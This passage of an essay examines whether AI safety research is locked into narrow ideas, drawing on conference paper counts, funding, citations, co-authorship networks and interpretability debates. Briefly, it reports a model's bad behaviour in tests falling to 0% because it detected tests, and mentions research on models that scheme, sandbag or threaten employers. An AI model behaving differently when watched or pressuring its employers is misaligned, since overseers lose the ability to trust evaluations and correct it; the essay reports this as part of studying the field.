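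A separate count at three of the same conferences showed a similar trend, with safety papers rising from 6.1% of the total in 2025 to 8.3% in 2026, excluding the last of the 2026 conferences, which had not yet taken place. The agreement is reassuring, but the two counts are not fully independent because both used DeepSeek models, which may make the same mistakes.

Neither count includes preprints, blog posts or the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. Much safety research appears only in those forms, so the counts measure how far the subject has spread into mainstream machine learning, not the size of the whole field.

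### Who pays for the research

The study behind the three-conference count also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations and funders. A language model then classified each name as an author's employer, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was credited in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute, the next two philanthropic funders. Philanthropic money for AI safety therefore seems to come largely from one source. But 120 papers is about 5% of the total, so most published safety research has no visible connection to that source.

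Acknowledgements are a poor measure of funding amounts, because a small travel grant counts as much as five years' salary. They also miss indirect support, since a researcher whose employer depends on Open Philanthropy's grants may not think to acknowledge them. Researchers at companies have no grant to acknowledge.

An overview by Arb Research lists the known funders of each line of research. Its section on evaluation, which means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, covers eleven lines of work and lists Open Philanthropy as a funder of seven. Governments and AI companies also appear often. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, funded the overview, but this gave the compilers no obvious reason to exaggerate the funder's reach.

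A dominant funder can still support a variety of ideas. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Those areas would all suffer if it changed its mind about AI safety, as suppliers do when their only customer stops ordering. But for now it may be funding more variety than several cautious funders would.

The same search of papers suggests that the established organisations' share of published research is falling. About 34% of the safety papers published before 2026 (roughly 450 of 1,330) had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). The earlier years are combined because 2019 had only nine papers, five of them with such a connection, which is too few for a reliable percentage.

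Some of this fall may not be real, because a list of known organisations is most likely to miss the newest ones. The compilers think they missed about 10% of connections, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. Most of the growth evidently comes from people outside the old core of the field. In March's simulation, newcomers improved an organisation's beliefs because they had not already learned those beliefs. But authors with no connection to a safety organisation may have learned its methods from its papers.

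### Whose work gets cited

Citations give some idea of whose papers people read. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. They found 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. When several institutions shared a paper, the researchers divided the paper and its citations in proportion to each institution's authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half of each.

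The six universities had authors on about twice as many of these papers as the companies did, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The real gap is probably wider for OpenAI, because the data omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

This is fairly good evidence that a few companies have an outsized influence, but it can't show their share of the whole field, because Strauss and colleagues studied only eleven institutions, chosen for their prominence. Citations also don't necessarily signal agreement, since many researchers cite a company's method because they have found a way to break it.

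Still, shared reading could narrow a field's ideas even if its researchers and funding were widely spread. Two students in Seoul and Toronto who never meet may overlook the same problem if both start from the same company's account of what makes a model safe.

### Who works with whom

The most detailed study of collaboration is about the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

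Of these links, 83.1% joined two authors in the same field. The figures for each field were lower, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a link between the fields is counted in both fields' totals but only once in the overall total. For example, if there were 277 links within safety, 214 within ethics and 100 between them, 277 of the 377 links involving a safety author would be within safety (73.5%), 214 of the 314 involving an ethics author would be within ethics (68.2%), and 491 of all 591 would be within one field (83.1%). If authors had paired at random, the overall figure would be around 50%.

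These sums include only two groups, yet Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the authors in the network as having worked on both subjects. The calculation must either omit those people or assign each to one field. They are the most likely to connect the two fields, so the 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation.

#### How much depends on a few authors

Roytburg and Miller then asked who connects the two fields. For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58.0% of these chains.

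Many of the paths in almost any network run through a few well-connected people, so the 58% does not by itself show a fragile link across a structural hole. To find out how much of it was due to the divide between safety and ethics, the study compared the real network with two kinds of random network. The first kept every link but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. The second kept each author's number of links but changed which authors those links connected. The table shows the share of paths that ran through the best-connected authors, before and after removing the authors with the most links.

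| | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With the "safety" and "ethics" labels shuffled, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths, so about nine tenths of the 58% does not depend on the labels. The larger difference from the rewired network shows that co-authorship as a whole depends unusually heavily on a few people, which may be equally true of other sciences.

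The results of the removal test are less alarming than they first appear. Roytburg and Miller stress that the top 1% carried no paths after 100 authors were removed, but the same happened in both random networks, presumably because the test had removed the people it was counting. Their figures for the top 5% show the real network decaying more slowly than the random ones, although they write that it decays far faster. After 200 removals, the top 5%'s share of paths fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, by 39 with the labels shuffled and by 59 with the links rewired.

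A simpler and more convincing measure is the share of pairs of safety and ethics authors who could reach each other within five steps. This was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, so the two fields are further apart than expected by chance, though not hugely.

The study defines safety broadly. When Silva reclassified 1,882 of its safety papers, only 27% met a narrower definition focused on highly capable systems. Most of the rest were about general reliability, such as how well an image classifier copes with unfamiliar pictures, or about machine learning with no special connection to safety. Some of the distance may therefore be between ethicists and engineers in general.

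#### What the papers discuss

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the same divide by analysing the content of papers. It covered 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and so captured some of the work that conference counts miss. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

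On these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged from the other field. Only 59 papers discussed the disagreements between the fields while also looking for problems to work on together, which the study calls critical bridging. About 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers never mentioned the other field.

The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because the study has no baseline comparable to the shuffled labels to show what share would be normal. A paper about one technical flaw in one kind of model has no particular reason to discuss another field. The scoring was also difficult. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

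Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields share many problems, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable tests and weak regulation. The two groups may therefore be duplicating some of each other's work. This could be useful where their methods differ, since one group may catch errors the other misses.

Both studies measure how separate AI safety is from ethics, but not how closed it is to everyone else. AI safety could consist of twenty groups that never speak to one another and still have few connections to ethics. Neither study records where authors live, so neither can show whether people in the Bay Area work mainly with each other.

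The evidence on links between companies and universities is mixed. Strauss and colleagues were surprised by how little the two groups wrote together. In the three-conference count, however, Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers but led only 42, so its researchers often worked on projects that other institutions led.

### How varied the research is

Counting lines of research is harder than counting people, because someone has to decide where one line ends and the next begins. Arb Research's overview lists eleven lines of work on evaluation, ranging from tests of whether a model can hide information in its output (1 to 10 full-time staff) to general tests of ability (more than 100). Outside evaluation, it covers methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge (10 to 50) and attempts to apply alignment to whole institutions and economies (5 to 10).

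Some of these lines of research are closely related. The overview has separate entries for tests of whether models deceive people, scheme over a longer period, or deliberately do badly in tests. It lists one paper on models that threaten their employers under both scheming and general attacks on models. Much of this is what Frenken and colleagues, writing about industries, called related variety. If a model can detect when it is being tested, most of these tests could fail at the same time.

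The compilers also warn that they are not specialists, spent about two hours on each entry, and mostly capture work on problems people already know how to write papers about. They would be most likely to miss the variety that comes from new ideas people don't yet know how to write up.

Silva's classification divides the 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025 into seven broad groups. A rough calculation with Frenken and colleagues' formula for unrelated variety gives 2.27 bits, against a maximum of 2.81 if all seven groups were equally large. That is as much variety as about five equal groups would have. The result depends on the choice of groups, as it does for industries, but it doesn't suggest that everyone works on one topic.

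Within the groups, 72% of the papers are about interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or training models to behave as intended. Deception, control of untrustworthy systems, tests of dangerous abilities and biological risks together account for only 28 papers. That count understates the work on these subjects, since Arb Research estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on tests for scheming alone, and many of their results appear outside conferences.

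Methods look more uniform than topics. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and about 1% studied people, compared with 69% and 10% of ethics papers. This could be a blind spot, since automated measurements may miss harms that develop slowly as people use a system. But most machine-learning research also relies on them, so the habit may come from computer science in general.

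#### How quickly the topics change

The mix of topics has changed quickly, and few industrial regions have changed their work as much in five years. In Silva's count, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while groups of topics mainly about attacking, testing or constraining models grew from 18% to 60%.

Some subjects' share of safety papers has fallen even though the number of papers on them has not. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, but that was 6 of 34 papers at first and about 8 of 1,282 later. Newcomers have mostly chosen other subjects. Work on understanding models grew from 19 papers to more than 400 even as its share fell.

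Which subject was largest in the early years also depends on how research is classified. In the three-conference count, robustness to deliberately misleading inputs was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva classifies much robustness research as reliability rather than safety, and so finds that interpretability and related work already dominated in 2020.

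A change of topic can show that a field is adapting or that it is following fashion. Much of the shift followed the arrival of chatbots, which gave researchers new systems to test and companies new faults to fix. If thousands of people move to the same new subject at once, the field has changed quickly but may be no more varied than before.

Cases where researchers give up a method they have invested in heavily are more informative about lock-in. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results from sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, and gave the technique lower priority. A group in a competency trap would have kept refining it. This is one team's decision. A proper measure would follow many methods from their first promising results and record how long researchers kept using the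 ones that failed.

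## Is a single AI safety hub at risk of lock-in? The analogy tested

The measurements show that money, citations and some of the largest organisations are concentrated, but not whether this has narrowed anyone's ideas. Several people in or near AI safety think it has. Their evidence is mostly experience and argument, so it can suggest how this might happen but not how common it is.

### Who makes the charge

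*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article based on interviews, describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings, mainly in the Bay Area and London. Many are one another's friends, colleagues or partners. The article warns that people in such a group may mistake agreement for truth.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. This doesn't make the charge less believable, since a publication has little to gain from annoying its funder, but it does mean that even some of the field's critics depend on the same money.

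The article also reports that David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asks researchers outside universities why they don't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They tend to tell him that they are too busy, don't know how to write such papers, or already work with everyone they want to talk to. The last answer describes network closure almost exactly, though this is one professor's summary of his conversations.

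*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that too much concentration leads to groupthink, and proposes shared offices in more cities, such as Seattle and Montreal. Its main evidence is that British and Bay Area researchers already have different priorities and improve each other's work by arguing. If that is right, the field already has at least two clusters, which is less worrying than having only one.

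Critics on the field's own forums also argue that people in Berkeley rarely meet conservatives, judges or civil servants, whose support they would need to change the law. They add that newcomers who all start with the same few books will tend to make the same mistakes. Defenders reply that many leading researchers know those books well and disagree with much of their content.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute make a more specific criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as a new phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later went through recordings of his own chimpanzee,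 Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

Summerfield and his colleagues find too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague theories and exaggerated interpretations in the scheming research. In one study of whether models cheat at chess, for example, the researchers' definition of hacking included making an unexpected move, which might just have been a bad one. Summerfield and his colleagues add that the papers come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects human-level AI soon. This claim is an informed impression rather than a count. They also stress that many of the papers follow good practice and that scheming may be a real danger.

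### Dependence on one funder or on the companies

Functional lock-in arose in the Ruhr because suppliers depended on a few large customers. An AI safety group can similarly depend on one funder for salaries, or on an AI company for access to its models.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares Coefficient Giving to the only buyer in a market. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. If they drop the idea, the funder never sees it and can't know that it discouraged them. His account is the best evidence for functional lock-in, but he works across several charitable causes and doesn't say whether the organisations worked on AI. He also advises donors and runs a small fund, and he acknowledges the conflict of interest.

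Lewars suggests judging dependence by whether anyone else could become a group's main funder if the current one left. The field went through something similar, on a smaller scale, when it lost the FTX Future Fund in 2022. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which tabulates 323 events in the field's history, estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety that year. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed in November, and some groups had to return their grants. Even so, the table lists 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year.

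The field evidently survived the loss of FTX's funding, but Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder. It would help to know whether groups with unusual ideas that lost FTX money closed or changed their plans more often than similar groups with other funders. If they did, dependence on a large funder was narrowing the research.

The best evidence against this kind of lock-in is that money is arriving from other sources. In the same table, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, although the table counts only itemised grants and leaves out donors' overall totals. Lewars expects $37 billion or more in new donations from people who have grown rich from AI. That could make groups less dependent on one funder but more dependent on the success of a few companies. A donor whose wealth is in an AI company's shares may not be eager to pay for research that suggests the company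 should slow down.

More funders would also make it more likely that someone backs a harmful project. If one funder has a 10% chance of approving such a project by mistake, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five such funders, deciding independently, will approve it. Good but unusual projects also become more likely to be funded, so the right number of funders depends on whether funding a harmful project or missing a good one does more damage. Lewars concludes that a handful of large funders would be better than one or a hundred.

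Access to models is harder to assess. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the newest systems, but access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

### Whether researchers explain away contrary evidence

Cognitive lock-in would mean that researchers keep a favoured belief or method by explaining away the evidence against it. The best examples both of this and of the opposite come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal calculations exactly how it produces its answers.

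*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) lists techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. One of them, the saliency map, is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers, so the maps can't have shown much of what the model had learned.

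Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability gets attention because Anthropic's leaders and certain grant-makers like it, not because of its results. They point out that in April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability. That fits cognitive lock-in, but it also fits an honest disagreement about what to conclude about other techniques when one fails. Hendrycks and Hiscott aren't neutral either, since they recommend a rival approach that Hendrycks helped to develop.

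The best evidence against cognitive lock-in is that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Neel Nanda and his colleagues announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Nanda presented it at the beginning of December in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and checks its methods on practical tasks.

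The team's account of its mistakes is unusually frank. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores on measures whose practical meaning was unclear. It had also predicted, mostly wrongly, that detectors built with the technique would cope better with unfamiliar data. People explaining away contrary evidence don't usually publish a description of how they fooled themselves. The team also changed course much faster than GM had.

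Its withdrawal was only partial. Nanda and his colleagues still regard full understanding as one bet among several, and they still study what happens inside models, though now for different purposes. Geographers would call this conversion, the use of existing skills for something new.

Other researchers openly disagreed with them. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, where he thanks Nanda for comments on a draft. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides have missed something. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if every project has to beat simpler methods on a practical task, work that aims only at understanding will die out. That would narrow the field in a new way, but for now researchers are pursuing several rival approaches and reading one another's work.

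The scheming research is a more mixed case. Single examples are weak evidence of how often models scheme, as Summerfield and his colleagues say. But one example can refute the claim that a model never breaks its rules, and some of the studies tried to do only that. At least one researcher whose papers they criticised has publicly welcomed the criticism and accepted much of it. The number of later papers by the criticised researchers that include proper controls will be a clearer sign of whether they have changed their methods.

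### Whether any group can block other approaches

Political lock-in in the Ruhr came from a coalition of companies, unions and public bodies that protected coal and steel. The closest match is probably in AI policy. Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* describes how the same few funders decided which groups to support, the same few universities and career programmes supplied the staff, and founders copied whatever had worked elsewhere. As a result, he says, safety groups tend to favour the same policies and rarely disagree in public, and a political mistake by one group hurts all of them.

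Leicht attributes this to path dependence and doesn't blame anyone, because the strategy worked very well at first. His account also shows why this isn't yet political lock-in. Groups that act together can't necessarily stop others from acting differently, and his main complaint is that these groups had too little political power by 2025. They have no equivalent of the Ruhr mining companies' power to refuse to sell land to newcomers, so they can't stop a professor elsewhere from trying another approach.

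AI companies have more power of this kind. They decide who can test their unreleased models and what their own staff can publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get through. This is one person's account, but the effect is plausible, and outsiders would struggle to detect it because the avoided projects produce no papers to count.

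Even so, if one company turns a researcher away, they can approach another or study a model that anyone can download. Summerfield and his colleagues were also free to criticise papers by Anthropic and by Apollo Research, a well-known testing organisation, while a government paid them to work at one of the largest organisations in the field.

Funders could help to settle whether good ideas are being turned away by giving experts a mix of accepted and rejected applications from a few years ago, without saying which were which. The experts would need to come from outside the field, because insiders might share the funders' preferences. If they rated the unconventional rejects as highly as the funded applications, something other than quality was deciding which applications got funded.

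### Where the comparison with industrial regions fails

AI safety has nothing like the Ruhr's pits and steelworks. A research team can start on a new problem within weeks, while a coal mine can only be used for coal. Nanda's team recommends spending about two weeks on an open-ended investigation before deciding whether to continue. Researchers do build up skills and reputations that suit one method, however, and these may be as hard to give up as a furnace.

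The field is also growing, while the Ruhr and Detroit had trouble changing when demand for their products fell. In a growing field, newcomers can take up a new subject without anyone having to abandon an old one. In the *Genealogy* table, theoretical and strategic work made up 67% of recorded events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 onwards. The first figure comes from only nine events, and the compiler warns that the counts partly reflect how thorough the search was for each period. But growth can hide rigidity. The Ruhr's close ties did little obvious harm in 1955, when its mines could still sell nearly everything they produced.

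Ideas also spread much more easily in AI safety than they did in the steel industry. Researchers post many results within days on free websites, where a student in Nairobi can read them as soon as anyone in Berkeley. An engineer in Youngstown in 1955 had no comparable way to follow what people were trying in other industries.

It is less clear how freely outsiders can enter. Anyone can publish a paper on AI safety, and most recent authors have no visible connection to the established organisations. Getting a job or a place in the main discussions is harder. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now close to Harvard's. People who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, an online venue for technical discussion, must first earn the trust of existing members. Selective programmes may lose some of the benefit that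 unselected newcomers brought in March's simulation, even if they choose only for ability.

### Why mistakes could last longer than in industry

AI safety is more vulnerable to lock-in than a manufacturing region in one respect, because its research has no customers whose purchases show whether it works, and its funders can't easily tell a good safety method from one that only looks good. GM's managers could dismiss Toyota for years, but they couldn't hide the fall in their own market share.

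If each year's results have a 30% chance of showing that a method is a dead end, researchers will find out after a little over three years on average. If the chance is 5%, it will take them twenty years.

A failure may even look like a success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, mainly because the model had become much better at detecting tests. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

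Nanda and his colleagues suggest practical tasks as a partial substitute for a market. For example, one group of researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether another group can find it. This gives quick and fairly objective feedback, but it can mislead. A lie detector may do well by catching models that write down their plan to lie, but miss one that lies without doing so. The systems that most worry safety researchers don't exist yet, so nobody can test a method on them directly.

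Gao thinks even the ambitious programme can measure its progress. He says existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests of understanding that he and his colleagues can devise. That score is discouraging, but it is hard to explain away. To measure progress from there, he says, researchers use weaker tests and make them harder over time.

Mistakes by an AI safety hub could also do more harm than mistakes by an industrial cluster. When Detroit's carmakers fell behind, most drivers lost little because they could buy Japanese cars. If nearly all safety researchers overlook the same flaw in a widely used AI system, there may be no rival group to catch it in time.

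### The case for staying close together

There is a good argument for concentration, based partly on trust. An AI company that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model risks having them leak its secrets or misrepresent what they find. It will take that risk more readily with people it knows, as New York's diamond merchants did. If researchers spread out and lost those relationships, they might have more varied ideas but fewer chances to test them on the systems that matter most.

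Closeness also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently hired a team, told Transformer that hiring people he already knows is much easier than vetting strangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in other fields.

Speed matters most if powerful AI arrives soon. The field may then need adaptation to present conditions more than adaptability to future ones. Suppose a concentrated field makes 10 units of progress a year. A more varied one makes 8 a year for five years while people explore, then 14 a year once they have found a better approach. The concentrated field stays ahead for the first seven and a half years. If everything important happens within three years, the gains from variety will come too late to help.

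But nobody knows how much time there is. Suppose three years and fifteen years are equally likely. The concentrated field would make 30 or 150 units of progress, an average of 90, while the varied field would make 24 or 180, an average of 102. Concentration would be better only if the chance of having just three years were more than five in six. The numbers are invented, but they show that someone can take short timelines seriously and still want variety.

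The argument for speed also relies on the group's shared belief that human-level AI is near. Summerfield and his colleagues say that the researchers who wrote the scheming papers have argued for this view. It may well be right. But if it is wrong, a close-knit group would be slow to notice, and meanwhile the belief would discourage the slower, more varied research that might correct it.

### Whether place is the cause

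If AI safety researchers do think too much alike, it may be because they have read the same things, come through the same training programmes, or needed to please the same funders, rather than because they live near one another. Leicht attributes the similarity of policy groups to funding and recruitment, an explanation that would apply just as well if every group were in a different city.

The ape-language research supports this doubt. The Gardners raised Washoe in Nevada, Francine Patterson taught her gorilla Koko in California, and Terrace worked with Nim in New York. Terrace was thousands of kilometres from the other two projects but at first made similar mistakes, because he wanted the same result and used similarly loose methods. He corrected them by analysing his data more carefully, which did not depend on where he worked.

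The differences between British and Bay Area researchers suggest that place matters somewhat, but they may be differences between employers, since each place has its own large organisations. Hendrycks runs an organisation in San Francisco but is as critical of mechanistic interpretability as anyone in London.

Researchers could separate these causes by comparing people in the Bay Area, people in London, and remote workers who have never lived in either place. They would ask everyone the same questions, such as which methods will still work on next year's models and which problems the field neglects. They would also record each person's employer, funder and training, the writing that most influenced them, and whom they discuss their work with.

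The simplest analysis would look at how often pairs of researchers give the same answer. Suppose it produced these figures:

| | Same city | Different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Same main funder | 70% | 68% |
| Different main funders | 58% | 55% |

Sharing a city here adds two or three percentage points of agreement, while sharing a funder adds 12 or 13. Opening offices in Seattle and Montreal would then do little good if the same funder paid for them all. A similar table could compare people who had read the same things or attended the same programme. Remote workers would be especially useful for testing the effect of reading, since they follow the same websites without sharing offices or parties.

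Experts also agree when they are right, so agreement isn't a fault in itself. The survey should include predictions that can be checked within a year or two, and the researchers should test whether people in one place make the same mistakes more often than people elsewhere. All groups need to answer the same questions, because almost everyone will get a hard question wrong, and a group given more hard questions would share more mistakes.

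A single survey still couldn't show what caused the agreement. Funders may choose people who already agree with them, and people may move to Berkeley because they already think like people there. Surveying people before and after they move or change funders would help. Comparing colleagues at the California and London offices of Google DeepMind or Anthropic would remove some of the differences between employers, much as comparing GM's factories did in Detroit's case.

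A lottery would give the clearest answer. A training programme could ask which participants were willing to work in either city, assign them at random, and repeat the survey a year later. If the Berkeley group had come to agree with one another and share mistakes more than the London group had, being in Berkeley would be the likely cause. The groups would be small, so the programme might have to repeat the lottery for several years to detect anything but a large effect.
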